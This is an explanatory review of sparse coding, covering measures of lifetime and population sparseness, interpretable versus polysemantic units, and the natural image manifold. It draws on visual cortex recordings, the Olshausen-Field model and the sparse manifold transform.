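# Sparse coding of interpretable neural units and how sparsity on the natural image manifold is measured

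## Sparse responses, interpretable units and the manifold of natural images

Sparse coding represents a stimulus, such as an image, by strong activity in a few units out of a large population. Neuroscientists use it to describe how the visual cortex processes natural scenes, and machine learning researchers use it to decompose the internal activity of artificial networks. A unit can be a biological neuron, an artificial neuron or channel, or one latent of a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs another model's activity from a few active latents out of many.

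One hypothesis associated with sparse coding is that interpretable units respond to few natural images. A unit is interpretable if a person (or a model standing in for one) who has seen examples of what activates it can predict whether a new image will activate it. A more recent version of the hypothesis adds that the few images that activate such a unit lie close together among all natural images, so a unit for dog faces, for example, would respond only to images in one small region. The two versions are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "sparse" for both.

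The older version owes much to the physiologist Horace Barlow. In *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, Rolls and Treves (2011) recount his 1972 proposal that sensory systems represent the world as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. At each higher stage of processing, fewer cells would be active and each would stand for something more specific. Barlow suggested that 1,000 active neurons might represent a whole visual scene, each conveying something about as complex as a word.

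The newer version of sparsity comes from a 2018 model called the sparse manifold transform. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) applied it to interpretability, claiming that more interpretable units are "more sparsely active across the natural image manifold". The natural image manifold is the small, curved part of the space of all possible images that contains natural images, with similar images near each other. They measured sparsity as the average distance between the images that activate a unit most. Barlow's version concerns how many images activate a unit, so a unit can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

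### Units, directions and superposition

Many units are not interpretable. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires for both cars and cats. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Someone who sees the images that activate such a unit has trouble naming what they have in common and predicting which other images will activate it.

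Single neurons may be the wrong thing to study. A layer of $N$ neurons turns each image into a list of $N$ activations. A direction is a list of $N$ weights, and its response to an image is the weighted sum of the activations, so we can study a direction exactly as if it were a unit. Each neuron is itself a direction, with weight 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others, but these directions are not necessarily the meaningful ones.

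Superposition is a proposed explanation of why individual neurons are often not interpretable. Natural images contain more features worth representing than a network has neurons. A network can still represent them all if it gives the features directions that are not at right angles to each other. Take two neurons and three features (horse, car and cat), with the feature directions 120 degrees apart. An image with only a cat in it gives a response of 1 along the cat direction and −0.5 along the other two, and a threshold at zero removes the negative values. If the image contains a cat and a car, the response along each of their directions is only 0.5. If it contains all three, the activations cancel out. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are present at once, which is one reason why superposition and sparseness occur together. It also makes neurons polysemantic, since the three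 features share two neurons.

### Why natural images fill a small part of image space

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, give two standard reasons for thinking that natural images occupy a thin, connected part of this space. Random pixels hardly ever form a meaningful image, and each natural image has close neighbours reachable by small changes, for instance to its contrast or brightness.

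Pope and colleagues also tried to measure how many dimensions that part has. Their method uses how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If the data lie on a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours; on a surface it multiplies the number by four, and in $d$ dimensions by $2^d$. The distances from an image to its nearest few neighbours therefore give an estimate of $d$. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates were between 26 and 43. They checked the method on artificial images from a generative network in which only ten inputs were free to vary, and the estimate settled around ten.

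The estimate for ImageNet is still uncertain. It was 26 with three neighbours per image and 43 with ten or twenty. The method also assumes that images are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which nobody has shown for photographs. But even the highest estimate is thousands of times smaller than the number of pixel values in an image.

Small pieces of images have a simpler structure. A 3 by 3 pixel patch has nine values, but patches from natural images concentrate around a two-dimensional manifold. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites this 2008 finding as support for the manifold idea. According to the same paper, the idea fails for independent variables. Distant parts of a photograph can be close to independent, so knowing the top left corner may help little in predicting the bottom right.

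Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) raise a more serious qualification in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*. They trained a network to assign a probability to every image in a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet. The number of dimensions around an image varied greatly with its content and with the size of the neighbourhood examined. Around some images, the probability extended a non-negligible distance in every direction of pixel space, which would not happen if those images lay on a thin sheet. Guth and colleagues present this as a challenge to the manifold hypothesis.

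"Manifold" is therefore best read loosely below. The claim about interpretable units requires a measure of distance between natural images, not a smooth surface with one fixed dimension. A unit's spread on the manifold is then how far apart the images that activate it are.

### Lifetime and population sparseness

Responses can be arranged in a table with one row for each image and one column for each unit. A unit has high lifetime sparseness if few of the responses in its column are strong, and population sparseness is high for an image if few of the responses in its row are strong. Barlow's proposal includes both, since he wanted few cells to be active for any scene and each cell to be specific.

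Selectivity in individual units and sparse activity across the population do not imply each other. If 100 units are shown 100 images and every unit responds only to image 1, each unit is as selective as possible, but image 1 activates the whole population. If instead unit 1 responds equally to all 100 images while the other 99 units stay silent, each image activates only one unit in a hundred, but that unit is not selective at all.

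The two agree on average if the units respond independently of each other. Berkes, White and Fiser note in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* that real neurons depend on one another enough to make the two averages differ. The evidence from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, is mixed. Rolls and Treves report that both averages were 0.77 on the ratio $a$ defined below for a set of 29 neurons and 20 images, and that the neurons' responses were nearly uncorrelated. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) found that population responses in the same region had heavier tails (more frequent extreme values) than the lifetime responses of single neurons.

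Part of the disagreement may come from how the data were processed. The experimenters scaled each neuron to the same average firing rate before computing the population value of 0.77. A few fast-firing neurons can otherwise make a population look sparser. Without the scaling, according to Rolls and Treves, the rates follow an exponential distribution, for which the ratio is 0.5.

The most common measure of either kind is the Treves-Rolls ratio,

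$$a = \frac{(\text{mean of } r)^2}{\text{mean of } r^2},$$

where $r$ runs over the responses in a column (lifetime) or in a row (population). If a unit is simply on or off, $a$ equals the fraction of images that turn it on. A unit that responds equally to everything has $a = 1$, and one that responds to a single image out of $n$ has $a = 1/n$. For graded responses Rolls and Treves give reference values: 0.75 for firing rates spread evenly between zero and the maximum, and 0.5 for exponentially distributed rates.

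A low $a$ means a sparse unit, which is confusing in a quantity that its inventors call "sparseness". Many later papers use a rescaled form that runs the other way,

$$S = \frac{1 - a}{1 - 1/n},$$

which is 0 for a uniform response and 1 for a response to one image only. The formula has nothing to do with vision as such. In *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* the same expression measures how selectively neurons respond to odours.

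Multiplying all of a unit's responses by a constant leaves $a$ and $S$ unchanged, as Berkes and colleagues point out, but adding a constant changes them. This matters for real neurons, which fire even when nothing interesting is in view. Rolls and Treves describe a neuron with a background rate of 20 spikes per second. Its ratio over 68 images of faces and natural scenes was 0.69, but subtracting the background rate lowered it to 0.19. Whether this neuron counts as sparse therefore depends on whether its response includes background firing.

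The ratio also reduces the whole response distribution to one number, so it is 0.5 both for a unit that is fully on for half of the images and for a unit with exponentially distributed responses.

A simpler measure is the fraction of responses that are zero. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* calls this non-firing sparseness and applies it to units of deep networks over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The measure ignores how strong the other responses are. It also breaks down with noise because a tiny response counts the same as a large one, an objection Hurley and Rickard (2008) raise in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. The usual fix is to count responses below some threshold, but the result then depends on the threshold.

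Skewness and kurtosis describe the shape of the response distribution after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Skewness (the average cube of the result) is positive if a unit has a long tail of strong responses. Kurtosis (the average fourth power) is high if extreme values are relatively common. Neither depends on the unit's average level, so a neuron with a high background rate and occasional peaks gets the same value as an otherwise silent neuron with the same peaks. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on the sign of the deviations. A unit that is on for a quarter of the images has the same kurtosis as one that is off for a quarter, although the first is three times as selective by the ratio $a$. A few outliers can dominate either measure.

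Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six desirable properties. One is that measured sparsity should fall when part of a large value is moved to a smaller one. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure wealth inequality, satisfied all six. They also state a more basic condition, that reordering the values must not change the result. They note that every measure trivially meets this condition and do not discuss it further.

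That condition is decisive for the manifold version of the hypothesis. If a unit responds only to dog faces and we randomly shuffle its responses over the image set, so that it now fires for a bridge, a bowl of soup and an elbow, the unit loses whatever meaning it had. Yet its lifetime sparseness and every other measure in this section stay exactly the same.

### Three units on a line

For example, suppose eight images lie at positions 1 to 8 on a line, with less similar images farther apart. Unit A responds with 1 to images 1 and 2 and with 0 to the rest. Unit B responds with 1 to images 1 and 8, the two least alike, and with 0 to the rest. Unit C's response equals the image's position, from 1 for image 1 to 8 for image 8.

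The mean response and mean squared response for A are both 0.25, so $a = 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25$. B has the same responses in a different order, so its ratio is the same. C has a mean response of 4.5 and a mean squared response of 25.5, so $a = 20.25/25.5 = 0.79$.

The spread takes one more formula. One natural choice is the average distance over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the unit's two responses,

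$$D = \frac{\sum_{i<j} r_i\, r_j\, d_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} r_i\, r_j},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between images $i$ and $j$. Pairs in which the unit is silent for either image drop out. With equal responses to all eight images $D$ is 3, the average distance between two images picked at random.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to images 1 to 8 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
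| Treves-Rolls ratio $a$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Rescaled sparseness $S$ | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Fraction of zero responses | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Skewness | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Distance between the two most activating images | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Response-weighted mean distance $D$ | 1 | 7 | 2.6 |

No measure of lifetime sparseness distinguishes A from B, although A is a clear example of an interpretable unit and B of a polysemantic one. The distance between the two most activating images distinguishes A from B but is the same for A and C, because the two images that activate C most, 7 and 8, also happen to be neighbours. The weighted distance over all pairs is different for each of the three units. For C it is 2.6, barely below the value of 3 for random pairs.

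C is a difficult case for the hypothesis. It responds to everything, and its responses cover the whole line, so it fails both the rarity and the closeness versions. Yet anyone who had seen a handful of its responses could predict the others, because they get stronger further to the right. If people can interpret units like C in practice, then neither rarity nor closeness is necessary for a unit to be interpretable, even if the three often go together.

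### Choices behind every measurement

On a line of eight points, the images and the distances between them are given. With real images, somebody has to choose them.

Sparseness is relative to a set of images. Adding images that a unit does not respond to makes it sparser even though the unit itself has not changed, and Hurley and Rickard list this as a property that a good measure should have. Narrowing the set can make units less sparse. With background firing removed, the temporal cortex neurons that Rolls and Treves describe had an average ratio of 0.33 over the full set of faces and other images, and 0.60 over the faces alone. A neuron can therefore look selective over a varied set of photographs but indiscriminate when the set contains only faces. The set also limits the spread, because a set of only faces has no very distant pairs.

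Klindt and colleagues tried three measures of how alike two images are. The crudest compares average colour. The second, LPIPS, is a perceptual similarity measure. It passes both images through a network already trained to classify photographs and compares the network's activity at several layers, using learned weights. The third scores 1 if two images share a category label and 0 if they do not. A red car and a red apple are close by colour but as far apart as possible by label, while a red car and a blue car are far apart by colour but share a label. A unit for redness would therefore appear compact by the first measure and scattered by the third. The label measure also has no intermediate values, so a cat and a dog score 0, the same as a cat and a lorry.

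The remaining choice is whether to compare only the most activating images or all of them. The interpretability index of Klindt and colleagues averages the similarity of a unit's top five images, while the monosemanticity score, from later work on sparse autoencoders, weights pairs from the whole set by how strongly both images activate the unit. In the example, the top two images could not distinguish A from C, which is a reason to use all the images. But weighting by response, like the Treves-Rolls ratio, is sensitive to a constant background response. If unit A has a background response of 1, it responds with 2 to images 1 and 2 and with 1 to the other six. Its two most activating images are still neighbours, but its weighted distance rises from 1 to 3.1, slightly worse than random, because the many weak pairs together outweigh the one strong pair.

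## The sparse coding model and recordings from visual cortex

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, based his case for sparse responses on the assumption that the nervous system needs to save impulses. His main proposal was that the relays between the sense organs and the cortex remove redundancy (the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted) while losing little information. He also assumed that in any short interval a nerve fibre either carries an impulse or does not. The code that uses the fewest impulses on average then gives common inputs the outputs with few impulses and leaves the outputs with many impulses for rare inputs.

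His smallest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose both inputs are usually silent and B hardly ever fires without A. Silence in both inputs is then the most common message, so it is coded as silence in both outputs. B alone is the rarest, so both X and Y fire for it. The other two messages get one impulse each, for example X for A alone and Y for A and B together. X then fires exactly when the two inputs differ, so its behaviour can't be described in terms of its response to A or to B separately.

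Economy alone can therefore produce units that represent a relation between inputs. This relation is easy to describe for two fibres ("the inputs differ"), but the same procedure applied to a million fibres could produce units that nobody can describe.

Barlow also speculated, "for entertainment only", that at the highest level a single active unit might represent everything we perceive at a given moment. A skilled writer can evoke a complex situation with about four words a second from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 53 bits per second. A million cells that together produce one impulse every tenth of a second would convey about 200 bits per second, and each cell would fire about once a day.

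In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow replaced the single neuron with the small group of word-like neurons described earlier. He added that a high firing rate means high certainty that the neuron's trigger feature (the pattern it responds to) is present. If that is right, a weak response means only that the feature might be present, and an experimenter loses little by counting only strong responses.

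Barlow left open which redundancy natural images contain and what code would suit it. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted two candidate codes. A compact code describes images with as few units as possible. Principal components analysis, the standard method for finding one, keeps the directions along which images vary most. A sparse distributed code keeps all the units. All are equally likely to respond over the whole class of images, but each is unlikely to respond to any particular image. Such a code has high population sparseness and high lifetime sparseness.

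Field argued that sparse distributed coding, unlike compact coding, can explain the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. A cell's receptive field is the region of the visual scene it responds to, together with the pattern there that it responds to most strongly. He measured the kurtosis of filter responses to 55 calibrated natural scenes, using filters tuned to different ranges of spatial detail. Kurtosis peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cortical cells. He traced the effect to the phase spectrum, which describes how the light and dark waves that make up an image line up, with edges appearing where many of them do.

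### Learning a dictionary from photographs

Field's measurements started from filters that already resembled cortical cells. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether such filters would emerge from random starting values if an algorithm optimised only for accurate and sparse descriptions of natural images. They wanted the filters to resemble simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process most visual input. A simple cell responds to a bar or edge at a particular position, orientation and scale.

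The model treats a small image patch $I(x,y)$ as a sum of dictionary elements,

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Each element $\phi_i$ is itself a small picture, and $a_i$ is the activity of the unit that goes with it. The activities change from patch to patch, while the dictionary is the same for all patches. The cost to minimise is

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

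where $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The function $S$ has to penalize activity spread across many units more than activity concentrated in a few. Olshausen and Field got similar results with $-e^{-x^2}$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $|x|$, and used the logarithm in their main experiment. The L1 penalty, $|x|$, is also common in later work. For example, *Sparse coding of pathology slides compared to transfer learning* uses it for microscope images of tissue.

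Suppose two units have squared activities that add up to 1. The L1 penalty is 1 if only one unit is active and 1.41 if both are equally active, at about 0.71 each. The logarithmic penalty is 0.69 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. A penalty on squared activity would be 1 in both cases, so it wouldn't favor the sparse solution.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed and the algorithm finds the best activities for each patch. They settle where the following rate of change is zero:

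$$\dot a_i = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $b_i$ measures how well element $i$ matches the patch, and $C_{ij}$ measures how much elements $i$ and $j$ overlap. The middle term makes units with overlapping elements compete, and the last term pulls every activity towards zero.

For example, suppose two elements of length 1 have an overlap of 0.8, and a patch consists of the first element plus a little noise, so that their matches to the patch are 1 and 0.81. Two independent linear filters would both respond strongly, with 1 and 0.81. The best reconstruction without a penalty has activities of 0.98 and 0.03. With an L1 penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the activities are 0.9 and exactly 0. The second unit is silent although its element resembles the patch, because the first unit already accounts for nearly all of the patch.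 The penalty also makes the first activity slightly too small.

In the second step the activities stay fixed and each element changes in proportion to

$$\Delta\phi_i \propto \big\langle a_i\,(I-\hat I)\big\rangle,$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction and the brackets mean an average over many patches. Each active element moves towards whatever the reconstruction missed. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the length of every element so that all the activities kept the same variance. Otherwise the cost could fall simply because the elements grew and the activities shrank. The adjustment also prevents units from dropping out of use. The penalty itself acts on one patch at a time, so it promotes population sparseness. Because all the units have to stay in use, the way to achieve this is for each of them to be active rarely.

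The model learned a dictionary of 192 elements from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest. The dictionary was stable after about 400,000 patches. Nearly all the elements were localised, oriented and tuned to one scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells. The agreement was good but not exact, since the elements were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and had a bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5.

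To test whether the edges came from the photographs or from the sparse coding algorithm, Olshausen and Field trained the algorithm on artificial images composed of a few isolated pixels, a few gratings or a few small striped patches. Each time, it recovered the components they had used. Principal components analysis of natural patches, by contrast, gave patterns that were not localised. It gave the same patterns for noise with the amplitude spectrum of natural images, so it had missed the edges altogether.

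Further support comes from animals raised with abnormal visual input, which changes the receptive fields they develop. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013) applied three sparse coding models to six such rearing conditions, and all three reproduced the changes observed in experiments. This is a harder test than matching normal receptive fields, since the same models have to fit several outcomes.

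The function that the model minimizes has no term for objects, categories or anything else a person would say about an image. People can easily describe the learned elements ("a bright bar tilted to the left, near the top") because natural images are full of edges and we have words for edges.

Activity can be sparse even when a dictionary has learned nothing. Before training, when the elements were random, the activities already had a kurtosis of 7, because the first step silences as many units as possible with any dictionary. Training raised the kurtosis to 20, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance.

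The sparse coding cost also has no term for the distance between images. A unit for a vertical edge can respond to a patch from a door frame and to one from a tree trunk, and no term encourages or discourages this. Olshausen and Field (1997) later examined dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Many different sets of activities can then reconstruct the same patch, so the sparsity penalty has a larger role in selecting among them, but it is still applied to each patch separately.

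### Sparser responses with a larger view

Recordings from V1 can test whether its neurons respond as sparsely as the model's units. *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (Vinje and Gallant, 2000) reports recordings from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The animals watched movies that simulated what a receptive field receives as the eyes jump around a photograph. The smallest movies covered only the receptive field, and the largest were four times as wide.

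The average sparseness $S$ over the frames of a movie rose from 0.41 for the smallest version to 0.62 for the largest, and in one neuron it rose from 0.16 to 0.53. By definition, stimuli outside the receptive field do not make a neuron fire, so the surroundings must have changed its response to the part of the movie inside the field. In 36 neurons that Vinje and Gallant analysed further, the surroundings suppressed responses about 4.5 times as often as they enhanced them, roughly as expected if V1 neurons compete as units do in the sparse coding model. Pairs of neurons also responded less similarly when the movie was larger.

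Vinje and Gallant also showed 22 of the neurons rapid sequences of gratings, and sparseness did not differ significantly from that for natural movies of the same size. V1 responses may therefore be sparse for any image with oriented structure. One would not expect this solely from a match between the neurons and the statistics of natural scenes.

Response timing has a larger effect on measured sparseness. Neurons often fired a burst just after a simulated eye movement and then fell quiet, even though the image stayed still. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the response over each fixation, the sparseness for the largest movies fell from 0.62 to 0.45. So part of the higher figure reflects when a neuron fired during a fixation rather than which image was in view.

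### Face cells, and the stages in between

Barlow expected activity to become sparser at higher stages. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, measured 14 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, several stages beyond V1. The animals saw 23 faces and 45 other images, mostly natural scenes, for half a second each. The average Treves-Rolls ratio was 0.65, which corresponds to an $S$ of 0.36 and makes these neurons less sparse than V1 neurons. When background firing is subtracted, however, the ratio is the 0.33 mentioned earlier and $S$ is 0.68, which makes them sparser than V1 neurons. Which area is sparser therefore depends on whether background firing is subtracted. The measurements also differ in timescale, since the inferior temporal responses are half-second averages and the V1 responses are to single movie frames.

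Rolls and Tovee had also selected only neurons that responded at least twice as strongly to the most effective face as to the most effective non-face image. A third of their images were faces, which is a larger share than in a typical sample of photographs, so the neurons would look sparser if tested on a more typical sample.

In the same study, a neuron's firing rate carried about 0.4 bits of information about which of 20 faces the animal was seeing, but only 0.07 bits about which of 20 other images it was seeing. Rolls and Tovee also arranged all the images so that those with similar effects on the 14 neurons lay close together. The faces were more spread out than the other images. One cluster of 21 images contained 19 faces, some leaves and a piece of fruit.

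This is evidence that the neurons distinguish among faces, but it cannot show that they respond to a compact region of the natural image manifold, because the distances between images were calculated from the neurons' own responses. If the neurons had responded to unrelated things instead, such as bridges and soup, those images would also have been close together on the map. Testing for compactness requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the units being tested.

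Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, measured lifetime sparseness for natural images in macaque V1, V2 and V4 and found no increase from one area to the next. V2 and V4 lie between V1 and the inferior temporal cortex. Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced increases in selectivity and tolerance produce constant sparseness along the ventral visual stream*, compared V4 with the inferior temporal cortex. In both areas, the average neuron responded at more than half its peak rate to about 10% of natural images.

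Neurons in V4 and inferior temporal cortex were equally sparse but responded to images differently. Rust and DiCarlo found that inferior temporal neurons are more selective for combinations of features than V4 neurons, but also more tolerant of changes in position and size. Greater selectivity reduces the number of images that activate a neuron and greater tolerance increases it, so the two effects cancel out. For example, a neuron that responds to a common curve at one exact spot and a neuron that responds to a rare shape anywhere in view could both respond to one image in ten. The images that activate the first might have nothing else in common, while those that activate the second would all contain the same shape. Counting the images that activate each neuron would not reveal this difference, as with units A and B on the line.

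### Neurons that electrodes miss

All of these studies used electrodes, and experimenters notice a neuron on an electrode because it fires, so they can easily miss one that responds to one image in a thousand. Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, say that classical single-cell recordings favoured highly responsive cells for this reason. If so, the published averages understate how sparse the cortex is.

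In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) had already concluded that he had put too much emphasis on compression and economy. He noted that human V1 has about a billion neurons, while the optic nerves have two million fibres. The code could still be economical despite this expansion if most V1 neurons hardly ever fired. But estimates of firing rates had risen once experimenters recorded from animals without anaesthesia, and he saw no convincing evidence for a large number of nearly silent neurons.

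Seventeen years later, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found much sparser activity in V1, which they reported in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*. They used a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active, so that a microscope can follow about a thousand neighbouring neurons at once. They showed 2,250 patches of natural scenes to two awake macaques and recorded 1,225 neurons in one animal and 982 in the other. For an average image, 0.49% of the neurons in the first animal (about six) and 0.42% in the second (about four) responded at more than half of their own peak.

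Average lifetime sparseness matched average population sparseness, with the average neuron exceeding half its peak response for 0.49% of the images in one animal and 0.41% in the other. The two averages have to agree under this measure, because both equal the fraction of cells in the neuron-by-image table where a neuron exceeds half its peak. The match therefore doesn't support Tang and colleagues' interpretation that the two kinds of sparseness go together. The values for individual neurons and images are more informative. Most neurons responded strongly to few images, and activity was sharply peaked across neurons for every image, so the averages were not produced by a few highly active neurons or a few images that drove many neurons.

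The 0.5% figure may be too high, because Tang and colleagues located neurons by looking for spots that lit up for at least one image and would have missed any neuron that never responded. The threshold, half of a neuron's peak response, also depends on the image set. Adding images can only raise a neuron's observed peak, and fewer of the old images then exceed half of it. This makes percentages from image sets of different sizes hard to compare. It may partly explain the gap between 0.5% here and 10% in the study by Rust and DiCarlo, along with the different brain areas and recording methods.

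The threshold also discards responses that matter. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of the 2,250 images an animal was seeing from the activity of all the neurons. It was right 54% of the time for one animal and 38% for the other, where chance is 0.04%. With only the strongest 0.5% of the responses, its accuracy was 28% and 21%, still well above chance, but it needed the strongest 30 to 40% to get within 1% of full performance. So the weaker responses help to identify the image and don't just reflect uncertainty about whether a trigger feature is present. They may also be part of what a neuron means.

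An average can also hide large differences between neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a study of 453 neurons in macaque V1 and 394 in V4, reports a continuum of sparseness in both areas. A section below covers the non-sparse neurons.

### Does the cortex become sparser with experience?

Sparse activity in adult animals does not show that the brain optimises for sparseness. Berkes and colleagues found that V1 activity in ferrets watching natural movies became less sparse with age. If the brain optimised for sparseness, one might expect responses to become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience, as they did in the Olshausen-Field model during training. Berkes and colleagues also found that V1 activity was sparser in anaesthetised rats than in awake ones, which makes it hard to regard maximal sparseness as the goal of normal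 vision.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that activity in some sparse coding models becomes less sparse during learning, as it did in the ferrets. These models minimize an objective that penalizes both activity and reconstruction error, so a network that begins nearly silent and reconstructs images badly can lower the total penalty by becoming more active.

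The reply reconciles sparse coding with the ferret data, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If sparseness can rise or fall during learning, a change in either direction is only weak evidence for or against the theory. There is also no absolute standard, because, as *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* points out, nobody knows how few neurons would have to be active for the cortex to count as sparse. The receptive fields are better evidence for the model than the amount of activity.

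### Concept cells

The best-known examples of rare and meaningful responses come from the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that receives input from the visual cortex. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight patients with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One unit responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to hardly any other pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume and her written name. Researchers later called such neurons concept cells.

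The recordings don't establish that each of these neurons stands for one person, because a patient can look at only about a hundred pictures in a session. Suppose a neuron responds to one in 200 of the things a person knows. The chance that it responds to none of 90 randomly chosen things is 64%, and if it responds to any of them, it will probably respond to only one and so look perfectly specific.

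Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse representation in the human medial temporal lobe*, estimated sparsity from the number of units that responded and the number of pictures that activated them. Their best estimate was that a neuron responds to about 0.54% of stimuli. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things, so each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 of them. Such a neuron is very sparse, but whether it is interpretable depends on how those things are related. A person could predict its responses quite well if they are all actors from the same television series, but if they are unrelated, the neuron is polysemantic and the experiment was too short to show it.

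### Which images, and how alike

The Halle Berry unit also shows why the choice of similarity measure matters. A photograph of her face and the letters of her name are far apart in colour, and a perceptual similarity measure trained on photographs would hardly bring them closer. They are alike only in that both refer to her. The few images the unit responds to are therefore widely spread under a visual measure but close together under a measure of meaning, and the recordings cannot show which description is right.

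Early in the visual system, the difficulty is that receptive fields are much smaller than the image. Tang and colleagues describe a neuron that responded most strongly when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell on its receptive field, and tests with artificial patterns confirmed that it preferred that curve. The receptive field was 0.8 degrees wide, in an image 4 degrees wide. The neuron's preferred images may be nearly identical within the receptive field but could have nothing in common elsewhere. They would therefore be close together on a manifold of small patches but scattered on a manifold of photographs.

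Barlow's later argument does give a reason to expect some kind of closeness among the inputs that activate a unit. To learn what usually follows an event, an animal has to count how often the event occurs. This is hard if the neurons active for that event are also active for many others, because the other events distort the count. Inputs that the animal needs to tell apart should therefore activate different neurons. Barlow adds that overlap is harmless when the animal should treat two inputs alike, because what it learns about one then carries over to the other. In a population that followed this rule, each unit would respond to few inputs, and those inputs would belong together. The objective function that Olshausen and Field minimised lacks the second requirement, which needs some measure of which inputs belong together.

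## The sparse manifold transform

Video provides one measure of which inputs belong together, since consecutive frames usually show the same things slightly moved. In *The Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Paiton and Olshausen (2018) used this measure by adding a linear step to sparse coding that learns from natural video which dictionary elements are neighbours.

The sparse manifold transform addresses a problem that arises when, for example, a bar drifts across an image patch. Suppose five dictionary elements show the same bar at positions 1 to 5. As the bar moves, one unit after another switches on and off, so the code changes abruptly while the image changes smoothly. The code also doesn't preserve distance. A frame with the bar at position 2 shares no active units with a frame with the bar at position 3 or position 5, so the code makes both look equally far away. The numbering of the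 units doesn't indicate distance either, because a learned dictionary has no order, and the units for positions 2 and 3 could be numbers 17 and 3,052.

Large dictionaries make this worse. They allow many different codes for the same patch, so the code can vary a lot between nearly identical frames.

### Dictionary elements as points on a manifold

Most elements learned from natural images resemble Gabor functions, striped patches that fade towards their borders. Four numbers describe a Gabor function well: its horizontal position, vertical position, orientation and scale. Chen and colleagues therefore treat each element as a point on a smooth four-dimensional manifold, and the dictionary as a sample of points, called landmarks, from that manifold. If an edge in the image falls between landmarks, the code activates several nearby elements whose weighted sum approximates the missing element.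 Earlier models had also arranged dictionary elements by how they are used together, but on a two-dimensional grid fixed in advance.

Patches are harder than elements to place on a manifold. Even a patch of 16 by 16 pixels can contain several edges moving in different directions, and edges keep entering and leaving it. The number of ways a patch can change therefore varies, and Chen and colleagues conclude that no manifold of fixed dimension describes patches well. Guth and colleagues later found a similar variation in dimension for whole images. The sparse manifold transform instead represents a patch as a few points on the manifold of elements. In one illustration, eight active units form three clusters, each representing one component of the patch, such as an edge.

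Klindt and colleagues use the word "manifold" differently from Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues place the units on a manifold, so each image is a sparse pattern of activity over the units, whereas Klindt and colleagues place the images on a manifold, so each unit is a sparse pattern of activity over the images.

The two descriptions agree for patches with a single edge, because such a patch looks like a dictionary element, but they can disagree for patches with several edges, because two patches that share a vertical bar may have nothing else in common. The transform could therefore describe dictionary elements correctly while its units are spread widely over the manifold of images.

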